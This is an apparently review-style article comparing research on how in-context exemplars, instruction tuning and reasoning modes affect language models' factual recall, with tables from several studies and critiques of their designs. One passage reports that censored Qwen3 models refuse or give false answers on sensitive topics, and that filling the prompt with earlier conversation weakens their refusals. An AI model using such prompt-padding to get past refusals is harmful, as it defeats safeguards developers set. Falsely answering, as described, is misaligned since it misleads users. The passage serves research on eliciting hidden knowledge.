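Answers alone produced nearly all of the gain, presumably because they showed the expected style. Mismatched answers hurt performance, most of all when their style was also wrong for the question. MT-Bench measures how well a model follows instructions, so the table is better evidence about format than about factuality.

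Lee, Atreya and colleagues (2023), in *Crafting In-context Examples according to LMs' Parametric Knowledge*, used factual questions from three datasets in which each question has several correct answers. They sorted exemplars by whether the model could answer them from memory. Exemplars it could not answer lowered its performance, and a mixture of known and unknown ones worked best. They suggest that unknown exemplars may lead the model to make up answers instead of retrieving them from memory. If so, exemplars affect how a model retrieves facts as well as how it words them.

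### Exemplars as a substitute for tuning

If tuning and exemplars both mainly teach a model how to answer, a few exemplars should make a base model perform much like a tuned one. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a prompt called URIAL, which has general instructions and three exemplars written in the style of a chat assistant. The exemplars are about renewable energy, a detective's interrogation and a friend who stole money. GPT-4 graded factuality from 1 to 5 for responses to 800 varied requests.

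The base model Llama-2-7B scored 3.14 without exemplars, 3.56 with plainly written ones and 4.16 with URIAL. Meta's tuned version, Llama-2-7B-chat, scored 4.26. With stronger base models, URIAL scored higher than tuning, with 4.50 against 4.29 for Mistral-7B and 4.65 against 4.54 for Llama-2-70B.

Three exemplars about energy, an interrogation and a theft cannot have supplied the facts for 800 requests. Lin and colleagues also used a search program to pick exemplars similar to each request. These were more likely to contain relevant information, but answers written with them scored 4.00, lower than answers written with the three fixed exemplars. But some of URIAL's gain may come from how GPT-4 grades answers. URIAL's answers averaged 200 words, against 87 with plain exemplars, and GPT-4 may rate a polished answer as more accurate than it is.

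A separate comparison gives more direct evidence that base and tuned models share the same facts. The researchers gave the base model the text preceding each token (a word or part of a word) in Llama-2-7B-chat's responses and checked which token it ranked highest. Its top choice matched the tuned model's at 77.7% of positions, and the tuned model's choice was among its top three at 92.2%. The differences mostly involved words such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry". Because the base model was always given the tuned model's preceding text, the agreement shows what it can recall after a helpful start, not what it would have written by itself.

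In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) applied the same comparison to models they had tuned themselves. With LoRA, which trains only a small number of parameters, tuning mostly changed how sentences began. Increasing the tuning data from 1,000 to 326,000 examples did not make the answers more factual. Full tuning, which can adjust every parameter, changed words throughout the response and made answers less accurate. Some of the errors came from similar examples in the tuning data. Meta's Llama-2-7B-chat outperformed all of their models, so their result may not extend to tuning with better data or with human feedback.

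In the main reply to the URIAL results, Zhao and colleagues found that URIAL usually scored below official tuning on MT-Bench. Llama-3-70B scored 6.40 with URIAL and 8.74 when tuned, and GPT-4's base model scored 6.50 with URIAL, compared with 8.99 for the tuned GPT-4. The gap was largest on follow-up questions, which URIAL's exemplars do not demonstrate. Sampling settings also explained part of URIAL's original success. When Mistral-7B-v0.2 always chose the most probable token, with a penalty for repetition, it scored 6.61 without exemplars and 7.00 with URIAL. Adding more good exemplars helped further, but the gains levelled off after 10 to 30.

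Exemplars are therefore only a partial substitute for tuning in producing a good assistant. The reply did not measure factuality separately, so we don't know how well they substitute for tuning in that respect. The overlap still explains why a tuned model should gain less from exemplars. Its training has already covered how to begin a response, what an answer looks like, and many kinds of request.

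### Training on known and unknown facts

Gong, Huang and Liang (2025), in *From Parameters to Prompts*, came closer to separating retrieval from format by first training every model on the format. They used Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, each in its base version and its maker's instruction-tuned ("instruct") version. They fine-tuned (trained further) one copy of each on EntityQuestions facts it had already learned and another on facts it had not. Both copies then answered 2,000 other questions in the same layout as in training, scored by exact match.

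The researchers sorted the facts by asking each model every question with ten different sets of four exemplars. A fact counted as known if at least one of the model's answers was correct. The table gives accuracy in percent for the "early-stopped" models, the versions that did best on the evaluation questions during training. The exemplars in the last column also contain a short analysis by GPT-4o of the person or place in the question.

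| Model | Facts used in training | No exemplars | Exemplars with unknown facts | Exemplars with known facts | Known facts and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base | unknown | 28.25 | 36.60 | 39.10 | 41.55 |
| Llama base | known | 40.30 | 41.45 | 41.75 | 43.45 |
| Llama instruct | unknown | 28.75 | 33.25 | 37.65 | 41.00 |
| Llama instruct | known | 39.20 | 39.45 | 39.80 | 41.20 |
| Mistral base | unknown | 21.15 | 26.55 | 31.70 | 35.35 |
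| Mistral base | known | 36.05 | 33.80 | 31.40 | 38.25 |
| Mistral instruct | unknown | 26.00 | 30.95 | 32.05 | 35.25 |
| Mistral instruct | known | 35.40 | 32.55 | 33.05 | 33.15 |

Without exemplars, the models trained on unknown facts scored 9 to 15 points below those trained on known facts. Exemplars with reasoning nearly closed the gap for the Llama models trained on unknown facts, adding 13.3 points for base Llama and 12.3 for instruct Llama. The Llama models trained on known facts gained only 3.15 and 2.0 points, and the Mistral instruct model trained on known facts lost 2.25. Exemplars without reasoning produced most of the large gains, adding 10.9 points for base Llama and 8.9 for instruct Llama after training on unknown facts.

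All of these models had already been trained on the answer format, so the exemplars could add little information about it. The exemplars could not supply the answers, because they concerned other people and places. The scores of the models trained on known facts suggest that many of the answers were available in the original parameters. The most likely explanation is that training on unknown facts led the models to produce answers that their stored knowledge did not support, and that exemplars partly reversed this effect.

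Comparing the two kinds of plain exemplar supports this reading. In the models trained on unknown facts, exemplars with unknown facts gave between half and four fifths of the benefit of those with known facts. The difference was much greater in models trained until they stopped improving on the training data. For instruct Llama trained this way, exemplars with unknown facts added 1.2 points, while those with known facts added 9.4. Both kinds have the same layout, so format alone does not explain the difference. The difference also fits the result of Lee and colleagues.

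The pattern on PopQA was similar but weaker. With reasoned exemplars, the Llama models trained on unknown facts gained 8.5 points (base) and 5.0 points (instruct), while those trained on known facts changed by +2.0 and −0.3. In another test, Llama and Mistral base models trained on 561 PopQA questions did about as well with exemplars as models trained on all 11,409. A small amount of training may therefore be enough to teach a model how to answer.

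Plain exemplars barely changed the factuality of long biographies, measured with FActScore, the percentage of claims in a response that a reference source supports. Only the base versions were tested, and their early-stopped scores changed by between −0.3 and +1.4 points. An appendix lists lower scores for Llama with exemplars, which would mean losses of 1.8 and 2.6 points. Neither set of figures is evidence that the gains on short answers carry over to long ones.

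Gong and colleagues also made some facts "unknown" by inserting symbols into names until Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct could no longer answer questions about them. After they trained the model on the altered questions, it scored 44.7% on similar questions, and 84.1% when the prompt told it to remove the symbols and think step by step. The prompt contained no exemplars, but the result shows that an instruction can recover facts a model seems not to have.

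### Weaknesses of the design

In this experiment, a fact is "known" if the model gave it at least once when prompted with exemplars. If the researchers drew all 16 random samples for each of the ten exemplar sets, the model had 170 attempts at every question, including the most probable answer for each set. It would answer some questions with few plausible answers correctly by luck. The definition may also help to explain why exemplars produced only small gains after training on known facts. Such training teaches a model to give, without exemplars, answers that it could already give with them. Exemplars then have less to add, whether they normally help with retrieval or with format.

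The choice of prompt also favoured the models trained on unknown facts, because the researchers tried three sets of exemplars and reported the one that worked best for those models. This selection is unlikely to have produced a gain of 13 points, but it could easily account for one or two. The remaining gap of 0.2 points between the two instruct Llama models is therefore weak evidence that exemplars removed the gap entirely.

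The models also differed from the versions people normally use. The base models had learned to answer questions, and the instruct models had been trained further on thousands of bare questions and short answers, so the differences between them may not match those between an ordinary base model and an ordinary chat model. The gain from adding reasoning to the exemplars is also hard to interpret. The stated limit on answers was ten tokens, which is too short for a written analysis. Unless the limit was higher for these prompts, the models benefited from the analyses in the exemplars while writing hardly any reasoning of their own.

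### The knowledge-graph account

Gong and colleagues explain their results with a graph, a set of points joined by lines called edges. Each fact has a subject $s$, a relation $r$ and an answer $a$, such as a person, "born in" and a town. For each relation, the graph has an edge from $s$ to $a$ if the model predicts $a$ when given $s$ and $r$. Their mathematical analysis uses a simplified transformer (the type of neural network behind these models) with one layer and fixed embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens.

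Training on a fact adds an edge between its subject and its answer. It can also add edges between neighbours of the subject and neighbours of the answer, because an adjustment for one token also affects tokens with similar embeddings. If a model copies the pattern in its exemplars when the new subject resembles the subjects in the exemplars, then a fact that exemplars can elicit tends to have many neighbours. Training on known facts would therefore add more edges than training on unknown ones.

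Let $E_K$ and $E_U$ be the edges of the models trained on known and unknown facts, $V$ the set of entities and $D$ the set of test questions. If every possible edge is equally likely, the expected difference in correct answers is

$$\Delta = \lambda\,(|E_K| - |E_U|), \qquad \lambda = \frac{|D|}{|V|^2}.$$

Exemplars temporarily add a set of edges $E_P$ to both graphs. An edge that is already there adds nothing, so the new difference is

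$$\Delta^{*} = \lambda\,\bigl[\,|E_K| - |E_U| - (|E_K \cap E_P| - |E_U \cap E_P|)\,\bigr].$$

Suppose the graphs have 40 and 28 edges and the prompt adds 20, of which 15 are already in the first graph and 6 in the second. The totals become 45 and 42, and the gap shrinks from 12 edges to 3. For reasoned exemplars, the paper adds a path from the subject to the correct answer to both graphs, so questions the path covers no longer contribute to the gap.

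The algebra is correct, but the conclusion depends on assuming that the first graph already contains more of the prompt's edges than the second, which is nearly the result the theory was meant to explain. The assumption that all edges are equally likely also fits facts poorly, because a person has only one birthplace and similar people need not share it. Likewise, positing a path to the correct answer assumes that the reasoning succeeds.

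The definition of an edge is also a problem, because an edge exists whether the model's prediction is true or false. A model predicts one token at a time, so each subject has at most one edge for a given relation. Counting edges measures how often the model names some entity, but the argument depends on how often it answers correctly. The theory also cannot explain why exemplars lowered the score of the Mistral instruct model trained on known facts, because adding edges never removes an answer. The theory is better read as an illustration of how related facts might support one another than as a proof that exemplars improve recall.

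### The thirty-point gains on MMLU

The study's largest gains were on MMLU, where exemplars added between 20 and 33 points to the early-stopped models. These gains are not necessarily recovered knowledge. The same paper also reports MMLU scores for the models trained on EntityQuestions, which were not trained on MMLU and answered without exemplars. The table compares the models trained on known facts.

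| Model | Trained on MMLU, no exemplars (%) | Trained on MMLU, with exemplars (%) | Trained on EntityQuestions, no exemplars (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base | 37.5 | 67.6 | 67.1 |
| Llama instruct | 35.9 | 69.3 | 69.5 |
| Mistral base | 35.6 | 58.5 | 63.0 |
| Mistral instruct | 33.4 | 61.1 | 60.7 |

The two experiments used different samples of MMLU questions, but that could hardly explain gaps of around 30 points. With exemplars, the models trained on MMLU scored about as well as their counterparts did without them. So the odd scores are the low ones in the first column, which are not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

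One possible cause is the answer format. The prompt asked for both the letter and the text of the chosen option, so exact match would reject a correct letter on its own. A ten-token limit could also cut off long options. The training may instead have damaged the models' ability to choose among options. The published scores are not enough to tell these causes apart, and Gong and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully explain the MMLU results. In either case, the 30-point gain from three exemplars does not reflect an equal gain in factual knowledge.

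The gap between training on known and unknown facts also widened for the base Llama model, from 2.6 points without exemplars to 12.8 with them. This contradicts the theorem that exemplars always narrow the gap.

### Learning a fact and learning to retrieve it

Newer work suggests that retrieval and format, treated so far as rival explanations, overlap, because the form of a request can determine whether a model retrieves a fact. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained small base models on invented countries and capitals. They first trained one model on 1,000 facts written as plain statements, and another on the same facts written in five forms, including questions and commands. They then trained both models on 1,000 new facts, written only as statements such as "The capital of X is Y."

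Both models could complete those statements for nearly all the new facts tested. Given the prompt "- Capital of X:", a form that neither had seen in training, the first model answered none correctly and the second answered 97.7% correctly. They had learned the new facts equally well, so the difference came from their earlier practice with other facts.

The practice did not have to be correct to help. Average accuracy on two unfamiliar forms of request was 1.2% after practice with statements alone, 98.5% after practice with the five forms, and 68.1% after practice that paired every country with another country's capital. Practice with currencies instead of capitals gave 94.4%. As with mislabelled exemplars, the model could still learn something useful about the form of a request from false content.

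The final words of the request mattered most. In a related run, changing the ending of the list request from a colon to "is" raised the statement-only model's accuracy on capitals from 0.2% to 81.4%. Leaving the request unchanged and replacing only the model's internal state just before the answer with the state from a successful request raised accuracy from 0% to 96.3%. A state taken from a request about a different fact worked almost as well, so the inserted state was not supplying the answer.

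Jang and colleagues studied training rather than exemplars, and their largest model had only 1.5 billion parameters. Still, their results show how a prompt could draw facts out of a model by changing only the form of a request. They also suggest another reason tuned models would need exemplars less, which is that instruction tuning gives them practice with many forms. That practice does not transfer to every form, though. The model trained on five forms still answered only 16.5% of requests beginning "X's capital is".

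### Where tuned models still gain

In Gong and colleagues' experiments, the prediction that tuned models gain less holds fairly well for short factual answers. On EntityQuestions and PopQA, exemplars with reasoning helped the base version more than the instruct version in all eight comparisons between early-stopped models, and plain exemplars did so in six. On MMLU, however, instruct Llama gained more than base Llama, by 31.4 points against 19.9 after training on unknown facts and 33.4 against 30.1 after training on known ones. If those gains came from correcting problems with answer format, instruction tuning had not prevented those problems.

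The prediction also assumes that tuning makes facts easier to retrieve, so it fails when tuning has trained the model to withhold them. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which often refuse to answer or give false answers on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models sometimes answer the same questions correctly, so they must have at least some of the information.

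The test had 90 questions on censored subjects and over 1,500 reference facts. Another language model graded each response from 0 to 100 on what the paper calls honesty. The scale rates accuracy and completeness, so it is closer to factuality than to the measure of honesty in the MASK benchmark. The researchers collected each model's own truthful answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and placed 16 of them in the prompt as earlier conversation. None of these exemplars came from the test, but they clearly raised the honesty score.

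Random chat exchanges unrelated to truthfulness also raised the factuality score notably. Casademunt and colleagues conclude that most of the effect comes from filling the prompt with earlier conversation, which seems to weaken the model's tendency to refuse. In Qwen3-32B, the benefit was greatest with 16 exemplars and smaller with 32. The researchers chose the number using only ten development questions, so the exact peak is uncertain, but they found no sign that truthfulness kept rising as truthful exemplars were added.

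The technique also worked on three much larger models, DeepSeek-R1-0528, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B. All three ran in thinking mode and had honesty scores below 30 without exemplars. With 16 truthful exemplars, they stated many more of the reference facts and gave fewer refusals and false answers. DeepSeek-R1 often wrote in its reasoning that the user had previously asked a wide range of factual questions, and this seemed to make it more likely to answer the sensitive question.

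## The same model with and without step-by-step reasoning

A reasoning model usually differs from an ordinary instruction-tuned model in training data, later training and often size, as well as in whether it writes reasoning before it answers. If the two score differently on a factuality test, any of these differences could be the cause. Turning reasoning on and off in one model removes most of the other explanations, because the parameters stay the same. Researchers can also compare the two answers to each question and count how many improved or got worse with reasoning.

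The two conditions can still differ in ways other than step-by-step reasoning. The model may have been trained more in one of them, developers often recommend different sampling settings for each, and the test may allow longer responses in one.

### Reasoning off, on and with an added cue

Ma and Hewitt (*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, 2026) tested four reasoning models on TriviaQA and on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches with answers from Wikipedia. They ran the models with reasoning on, with reasoning off, and with reasoning on and the words "think step-by-step" added to the prompt. They switched reasoning off by forcing the model to leave its reasoning block empty. For contrast, they also ran the models on MATH, a set of competition problems.

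Another language model extracted one answer from each factual response, and the answer counted as correct if it contained a reference answer. The same models score much lower under exact match. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Condition | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | reasoning off | 45.2 | 24.6 | 25.9 |
| | reasoning on | 60.1 | 30.7 | 80.9 |
| | reasoning on, with cue | 61.2 | 32.0 | 80.4 |
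| Olmo-3-7B-Think | reasoning off | 41.4 | 23.1 | 71.6 |
| | reasoning on | 55.1 | 28.0 | 85.8 |
| | reasoning on, with cue | 56.1 | 28.7 | 84.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | reasoning off | 11.8 | 6.8 | 65.5 |
| | reasoning on | 12.7 | 7.4 | 64.9 |
| | reasoning on, with cue | 12.8 | 7.6 | 64.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | reasoning on | 90.8 | 57.0 | 90.4 |
| | reasoning on, with cue | 91.5 | 58.1 | 91.6 |

Reasoning added 14.9 points on TriviaQA and 6.1 on Natural Questions for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Olmo gained 13.7 and 4.9 points on the same tests. The smallest model, which learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek's much larger R1, gained less than a point on either test. It may have stored too few of the facts for reasoning to help.

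On MATH, reasoning added 55 points for GPT-OSS-20B but 14.2 for Olmo, about the same as Olmo's gain on TriviaQA. Olmo and the R1 distillation solved about two thirds or more of the problems even with reasoning off. A model with an empty reasoning block can still work through a problem in its visible answer, so turning reasoning off may have reduced step-by-step work less in these two models than in GPT-OSS-20B.

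The added cue raised all eight factual scores by 0.1 to 1.3 points, and four of the gains were statistically significant. On MATH it lowered the three open models' scores by 0.5 to 1.0 points. Ma and Hewitt conclude that the models already reason about as well as they can in mathematics, where their training rewarded it, but have room to improve on factual questions. GPT-5.2 doesn't fit this account well, because the cue helped it more on MATH (1.2 points) than on TriviaQA (0.7). The cue had only a small effect on these models, which already reason by default.

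Training had a larger effect than the cue. Ma and Hewitt used reinforcement learning to train GPT-OSS-20B further on TriviaQA, rewarding correct answers. Its accuracy rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on TriviaQA and from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions, which the training did not include. On SimpleQA it rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%, which could be chance. The reasoning texts grew from 94 to 107 tokens on average but did not look consistently better. Often the trained model just named the right answer earlier.

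### Facts that a model stores but does not recall

If reasoning raises a model's factual score while its parameters stay fixed, the model must be using something it already had. To examine this fact by fact, Calderon and colleagues took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, wrote ten questions about each, and sampled eight answers to every question from 13 models, with and without reasoning.

The researchers tested whether a model had encoded a fact by showing it the opening of a Wikipedia article, cut off just before the answer. One article is about the Scottish band Love and Money, which three members of an earlier band formed with the bassist Bobby Paterson. The model saw the text up to "along with bassist" and had to continue it. In a second version, a question replaced the unfinished sentence. The researchers always turned the model's thinking off for these tests so that it could not work out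 the answer from other facts.

To find out whether the model could recall the fact, they removed the passage and asked four ordinary questions. Two asked for the item that comes later in the article (the bassist) and two were "reverse" questions, which asked for the earlier one. Each question received a grade,

$$g(q) = \frac{\text{correct answers}}{\text{correct answers} + \text{incorrect answers}}.$$

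A fact counted as encoded if $g(q)$ exceeded 0.5 on at least one of the two passage tasks, and as known if $g(q)$ exceeded 0.5 on all four questions. The second requirement is much stricter, so part of the gap between encoded and known facts comes from the definitions. However, the gap remained when the researchers changed the 0.5 threshold.

The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them without thinking, and 11% to 12% with thinking. In the reasoning models, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, and at most about 20% of the facts that were not encoded.

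Step-by-step reasoning helped most where direct recall was weakest. Gemini 3 Pro gained 20.1 points on facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 11.3 on facts from the most-viewed fifth. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones.

Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations for why thinking helps. It might make answers more varied, so that a correct one turns up more often by chance. It might let the model derive the answer from other facts, for instance by working out which Manchester club a new band would have played in. Or it might help the model retrieve the fact itself. Thinking made the reasoning models more consistently correct, which counts strongly against the first explanation, because more varied answers cannot make a model more consistent.

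The case against derivation is weaker. Each question needs only one fact, and thinking recovered far more encoded facts than unencoded ones, as one would expect if it aids retrieval. But a model that hasn't stored a fact has probably stored less about the subject, so derivation would also fail more often for unencoded facts. Retrieval is still the simpler explanation, and experiments that alter the reasoning text give more direct evidence of how the reasoning works.

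### Chain-of-thought prompting and consistency

An ordinary instruction-tuned model usually has no thinking mode, but users can ask it to reason. Calderon and colleagues tested this by giving chain-of-thought prompts to GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemma 3. The effect was quite different from that of thinking mode, and it shows up only in a measure that distinguishes occasional correct answers from consistently correct ones.

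The measure, called correct≥p, starts from $n$ sampled answers to a question, of which $k$ are correct. It estimates how likely the model would be to get at least a share $p$ of the answers right if it answered $n$ times again:

$$P(\text{at least } m \text{ correct}) = 1 - \sum_{i=0}^{m-1}\binom{n}{i}\left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^{i}\left(\frac{n-k}{n}\right)^{n-i},$$

where $m$ is $pn$ rounded up to a whole number.

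A question counts at level $p$ if this probability is above 0.5, and the score is the percentage of questions that count. Suppose a model names the venue of Oasis's first gig correctly in two answers out of eight. The chance of at least one correct answer in another eight is 0.90, so the question counts at $p = 0.125$. The chance of at least seven correct answers is below 0.001, so the question does not count at $p = 0.875$.

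If the mean of a binomial distribution is a whole number, the median is the same number, so the probability in the formula exceeds 0.5 exactly when $k$ is at least $m$. With eight graded answers, correct≥0.875 is the percentage of questions the model answered correctly seven or eight times.

An invented example with two questions shows how the two ends of the scale can move in opposite directions:

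| | Question A | Question B | Correct≥0.125 | Correct≥0.875 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| After reasoning | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Chain-of-thought prompting made the Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters more likely to give at least one correct answer but less likely to be correct consistently. GPT-4.1 improved modestly in both respects. Gemini and GPT-5 models in thinking mode improved across the whole range.

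For Gemma 3, whether chain-of-thought prompting appears to help or hurt could depend on the measure. It would raise pass@8 but lower the score on a test that required the right answer nearly every time. The average of correct≥p over the eight possible levels equals ordinary accuracy, so gains at low values of p offset losses at high values. A small change in accuracy is therefore hard to interpret, because reliability may have changed a lot.

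Chain-of-thought prompting narrowed the gap between popular and rare facts in GPT-4.1, but not in Gemma 3 or GPT-4.1-mini. This pattern, together with the loss of consistency, suggests that the prompt mostly made the weaker models' answers more varied. If so, the benefits of thinking mode may depend on the training behind it, and a prompt alone will not reproduce them.

Calderon and colleagues call this evidence suggestive but inconclusive, because the models that received chain-of-thought prompts also differ from the others in size, data and later training. Such differences might also explain why GPT-4.1 did better than Gemma 3. A more decisive test would run the same hybrid model twice, once with a chain-of-thought prompt and thinking mode off, and once with thinking mode on.

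### Answers that reasoning corrects and answers it spoils

Calderon and colleagues' categories record the facts that thinking recovers but not those it loses. A fact that a model knows directly stays in the "direct recall" category even if the model gets it wrong after thinking. In *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) counted changes in both directions. They ran five sizes of Alibaba's hybrid Qwen3 model on TriviaQA with thinking mode off and on, and graded the answers with Qwen3-32B.

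The table gives their results as percentages of all questions. The last two columns instead show the share of wrong answers that thinking corrected and the share of right answers that it made wrong, both calculated from those results.

| Parameters | Correct, off | Correct, on | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Net gain | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
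| 1.7 billion | 24.7 | 31.6 | 12.32 | 5.38 | 6.94 | 16.4 | 21.8 |
| 4 billion | 39.8 | 46.1 | 12.15 | 5.83 | 6.32 | 20.2 | 14.7 |
| 8 billion | 52.2 | 56.4 | 11.74 | 7.50 | 4.24 | 24.6 | 14.4 |
| 14 billion | 59.1 | 62.8 | 10.45 | 6.75 | 3.70 | 25.6 | 11.4 |
| 32 billion | 61.2 | 65.1 | 10.22 | 6.27 | 3.95 | 26.3 | 10.2 |

With step-by-step reasoning, the 8-billion-parameter model corrected its answers to 11.74% of all questions but changed correct answers to wrong ones on 7.50%. The net gain was 4.24 points, although 19% of the answers changed, and the model lost about one in seven of the answers it had first given correctly. For example, it first answered correctly that Australia administers Christmas Island, then changed its answer to the United Kingdom after reasoning.

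The net gain shrinks with size, which might suggest that larger models use reasoning less well. The last two columns show the opposite. Let $a$ be the accuracy without thinking, $c$ the share of wrong answers that thinking corrects and $s$ the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

$$\text{net gain} = c(1-a) - s\,a.$$

From the smallest model to the largest, $c$ rises from 16.4% to 26.3% and $s$ falls from 21.8% to 10.2%. The larger models gain less overall because they start with fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to lose.

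Wang and colleagues call the change from a right answer to a wrong one "thinking-induced hallucination". The term is somewhat too strong, because their scoring counts "I don't know" as incorrect, so some of the new wrong answers may have been abstentions.

Chance also accounts for some of the changes. The models sampled their answers at random, so two runs in the same mode would differ on some questions. If a model has probability $q$ of answering a question correctly in either mode, it will go from right to wrong with probability $q(1-q)$, which can be as high as 25%, even if thinking has no effect. The table doesn't compare two runs in the same mode, so we can't tell from it how many of the changes are due to chance. Those changes should cancel out in the net gain.

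Repeated sampling gives some evidence of how many changes are stable. To select training data, Wang and colleagues sampled six answers per mode to 76,523 other TriviaQA questions. With the 4-billion-parameter model, 5,660 questions (7.4%) showed a large and consistent difference between the modes, whereas 18% of answers changed in the single comparison. The selection rule was strict, so the remaining changes were not all due to chance. The selected questions included some that the model reliably answered better without thinking, so the harm is real in at least some cases.

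The balance between answers that thinking corrects and answers it spoils varies between tests. On NQ_Open, a version of Natural Questions, thinking corrected 9.42% of the 8-billion-parameter model's answers and spoiled 8.12%. On PopQA, it gave the smallest model no gain. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it spoiled less than 2% of answers at every model size, because the problem contains what the model needs to check its steps. Across six factual tests, thinking raised all 12 scores of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, by an average of 2.5 points for the 4-billion model and 1.9 for the 8-billion model.

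These gains are much smaller than those in Ma and Hewitt's experiment. Olmo-3-7B-Think scored 41.4% on TriviaQA with reasoning off and gained 13.7 points with it on, while the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 started at 39.8% and gained 6.3 points. The two studies used different graders, but a more likely reason for the gap is that Qwen3 was trained with a mode for answering directly, whereas Ma and Hewitt had to force an empty reasoning block. This unfamiliar format may have lowered the scores with reasoning off and so inflated their 14- and 15-point gains. The Qwen3 figures are therefore probably a better guide to what reasoning itself adds.

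If thinking helps on some questions and harms on others, it would be best to use it only where it helps. That is hard to judge from the question alone. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to choose the mode for each question, but the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 26.6% with it, below the 27.6% it scored with thinking always on. Reinforcement learning that compared the model's reasoned answers with its direct ones worked better. It raised the average to 29.6% and, in the 4-billion-parameter model, reduced the share of correct direct answers that became wrong with thinking.

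### When the prompt supplies the facts

In a closed-book test, reasoning can only draw on what the model has stored. If the prompt contains the facts, reasoning can also help the model combine them, which is closer to how reasoning helps in mathematics. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tested models on descriptions of simple grid worlds, chess positions and records of terminal sessions. It counted every wrong answer as a hallucination, so the figures below are error rates in percent.

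| Test | Model | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid worlds, all questions | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.9 | 6.4 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.2 | 7.7 |
| Grid worlds, cause and effect | Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.1 | 25.2 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.7 | 24.0 |
| Chess | Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3 | 24.7 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.7 | 19.8 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 48.3 | 0.3 |

GPT-5.5's gain on chess is far larger than any gain on closed-book questions. The position is in the prompt, and the model can work out the consequences of a move one square at a time. However, part of the gain may come from the length limits. By default, models had 256 tokens for an answer and about 16,000 more for thinking. Liu and colleagues warn that, for this reason, their comparison of reasoning and standard models on the terminal tests is not controlled.

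Thinking made both Claude models slightly better at identifying what a grid world contained but clearly worse at predicting what would happen in it, such as where a flood would spread. Liu and colleagues suggest that a longer reasoning text gives a model more chances to invent intermediate states. On the terminal records, thinking at its highest setting raised Sonnet's accuracy from 79.2% to 86.2%. GPT-5.5 also improved overall with reasoning, but at three of its four effort levels it was worse at recognising questions that the record could not answer than it was without reasoning.

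In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,200 questions about Wikipedia excerpts. To prevent models from answering from stored facts, they also made ten versions of each excerpt with invented people, places and numbers in place of the real ones. On questions that required reasoning, Olmo-3-7B-Think beat Olmo-3-7B-Instruct by 15.0 points with the real excerpts and 12.6 points with the invented ones, so most of the advantage remained when the model could not have known the answers beforehand. The two models were trained separately, which may explain some of the difference.

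The same study varied the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-20B without changing its parameters. Accuracy on the real excerpts was 90.8% at low effort, 94.3% at medium and 92.7% at high, and accuracy on the invented excerpts also rose and then fell. More reasoning can therefore reduce accuracy even when the model is given all the information it needs.

### Whether reasoning models hallucinate more

Tests that turn reasoning on and off in the same model mostly show that it improves factual accuracy, yet many researchers have reported that reasoning models hallucinate more. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes two studies as consistently finding higher hallucination rates in these models, but *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) calls the question debated for models that have undergone full reasoning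 training.

One of those two studies, *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), found mixed results. It compared 12 reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts, usually the models they were trained from. Some developers had fine-tuned the model on written reasoning and then applied reinforcement learning, while others had used only one of these methods. The table shows the range of accuracy changes, in points.

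| Reasoning training | Models | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 4 | +0.6 to +4.7 | +2.2 to +4.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 3 | −3.8 to +0.6 | −29.9 to −5.6 |
| Fine-tuning only | 5 | −5.0 to +0.1 | −16.0 to +1.7 |

All four models with both kinds of training improved on both tests, so the survey's "consistently" is wrong for this study. The large losses came from models with only one kind, and Yao and colleagues attribute them to the incomplete training. But in 11 of the 12 comparisons the two models had different parameters, so a lower score could mean that the training damaged the model's ability to recall facts, whether or not it wrote any reasoning. Only the Qwen3-32B comparison switched reasoning on and off in the same model. With reasoning on, its score rose from 61.1% to 65.1% on TriviaQA and from 5.8% to 6.7% on SimpleQA.

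The measured effect of reasoning on Qwen3-14B depends on what the model is compared with. Yao and colleagues classed it among the models with fine-tuning only and compared it with its base model, giving both three exemplars in the prompt. Qwen3-14B scored 1.7 points higher than the base model on TriviaQA and 2.6 points lower on SimpleQA, a slight loss on average. Wang and colleagues compared Qwen3-14B with itself and found that thinking raised its TriviaQA score by 3.7 points. Both studies put its TriviaQA score with thinking at between 62% and 63%. The gains differ mainly because the base model with exemplars scored 60.6%, while Qwen3-14B with thinking off scored 59.1%. Later training may have made direct recall slightly worse, and thinking more than made up for it on this test.

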